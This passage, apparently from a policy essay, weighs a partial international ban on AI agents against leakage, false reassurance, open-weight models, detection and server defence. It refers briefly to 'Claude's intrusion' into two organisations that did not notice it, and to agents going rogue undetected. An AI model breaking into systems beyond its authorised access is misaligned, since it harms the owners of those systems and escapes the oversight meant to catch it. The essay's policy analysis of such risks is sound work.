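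The argument that a ban would drive AI development to countries outside it is weaker when the member countries have no frontier developers, because there is little development to drive away. For the same reason, their ban would prevent little. Leakage matters most for a treaty that includes some strong developers but not their rivals, and this is also the sort of treaty that could achieve something.

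The second reply is that a treaty would make people feel safer than they are. The mine ban carried less of this risk because injured people kept arriving at hospitals, and the Monitor counted them every year. With AI agents, a government could report for years that none had gone rogue on its territory because nobody had looked. Politicians who had signed a treaty might also resist paying for server protection against a problem they claimed to have solved. There is no direct evidence that an AI treaty would create this false sense of safety, but the two organisations that did not notice Claude's intrusion show how easily it could happen.

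Which side is right depends mostly on facts that differ from year to year.

| Condition | Favours a partial ban | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable developers | Several are in member countries | Nearly all are in holdout states |
| Moving abroad | Developers need members' chips, staff or customers | They can leave at little cost |
| Open-weight models | They stay well behind the best closed ones | They catch up within months |
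| Detection | Investigators can trace an agent to its developer | Break-ins go unnoticed |
| Defence | Members protect their servers as well | Members rely on the treaty |

As of late 2026, the first and third conditions count against a ban, the third because OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The second is mixed, because AI companies want European customers but could probably manage without them for a while. Detection is poor, though companies have begun to look harder since July. Members can decide only the last condition for themselves, and they could start on it before agreeing on what to prohibit.
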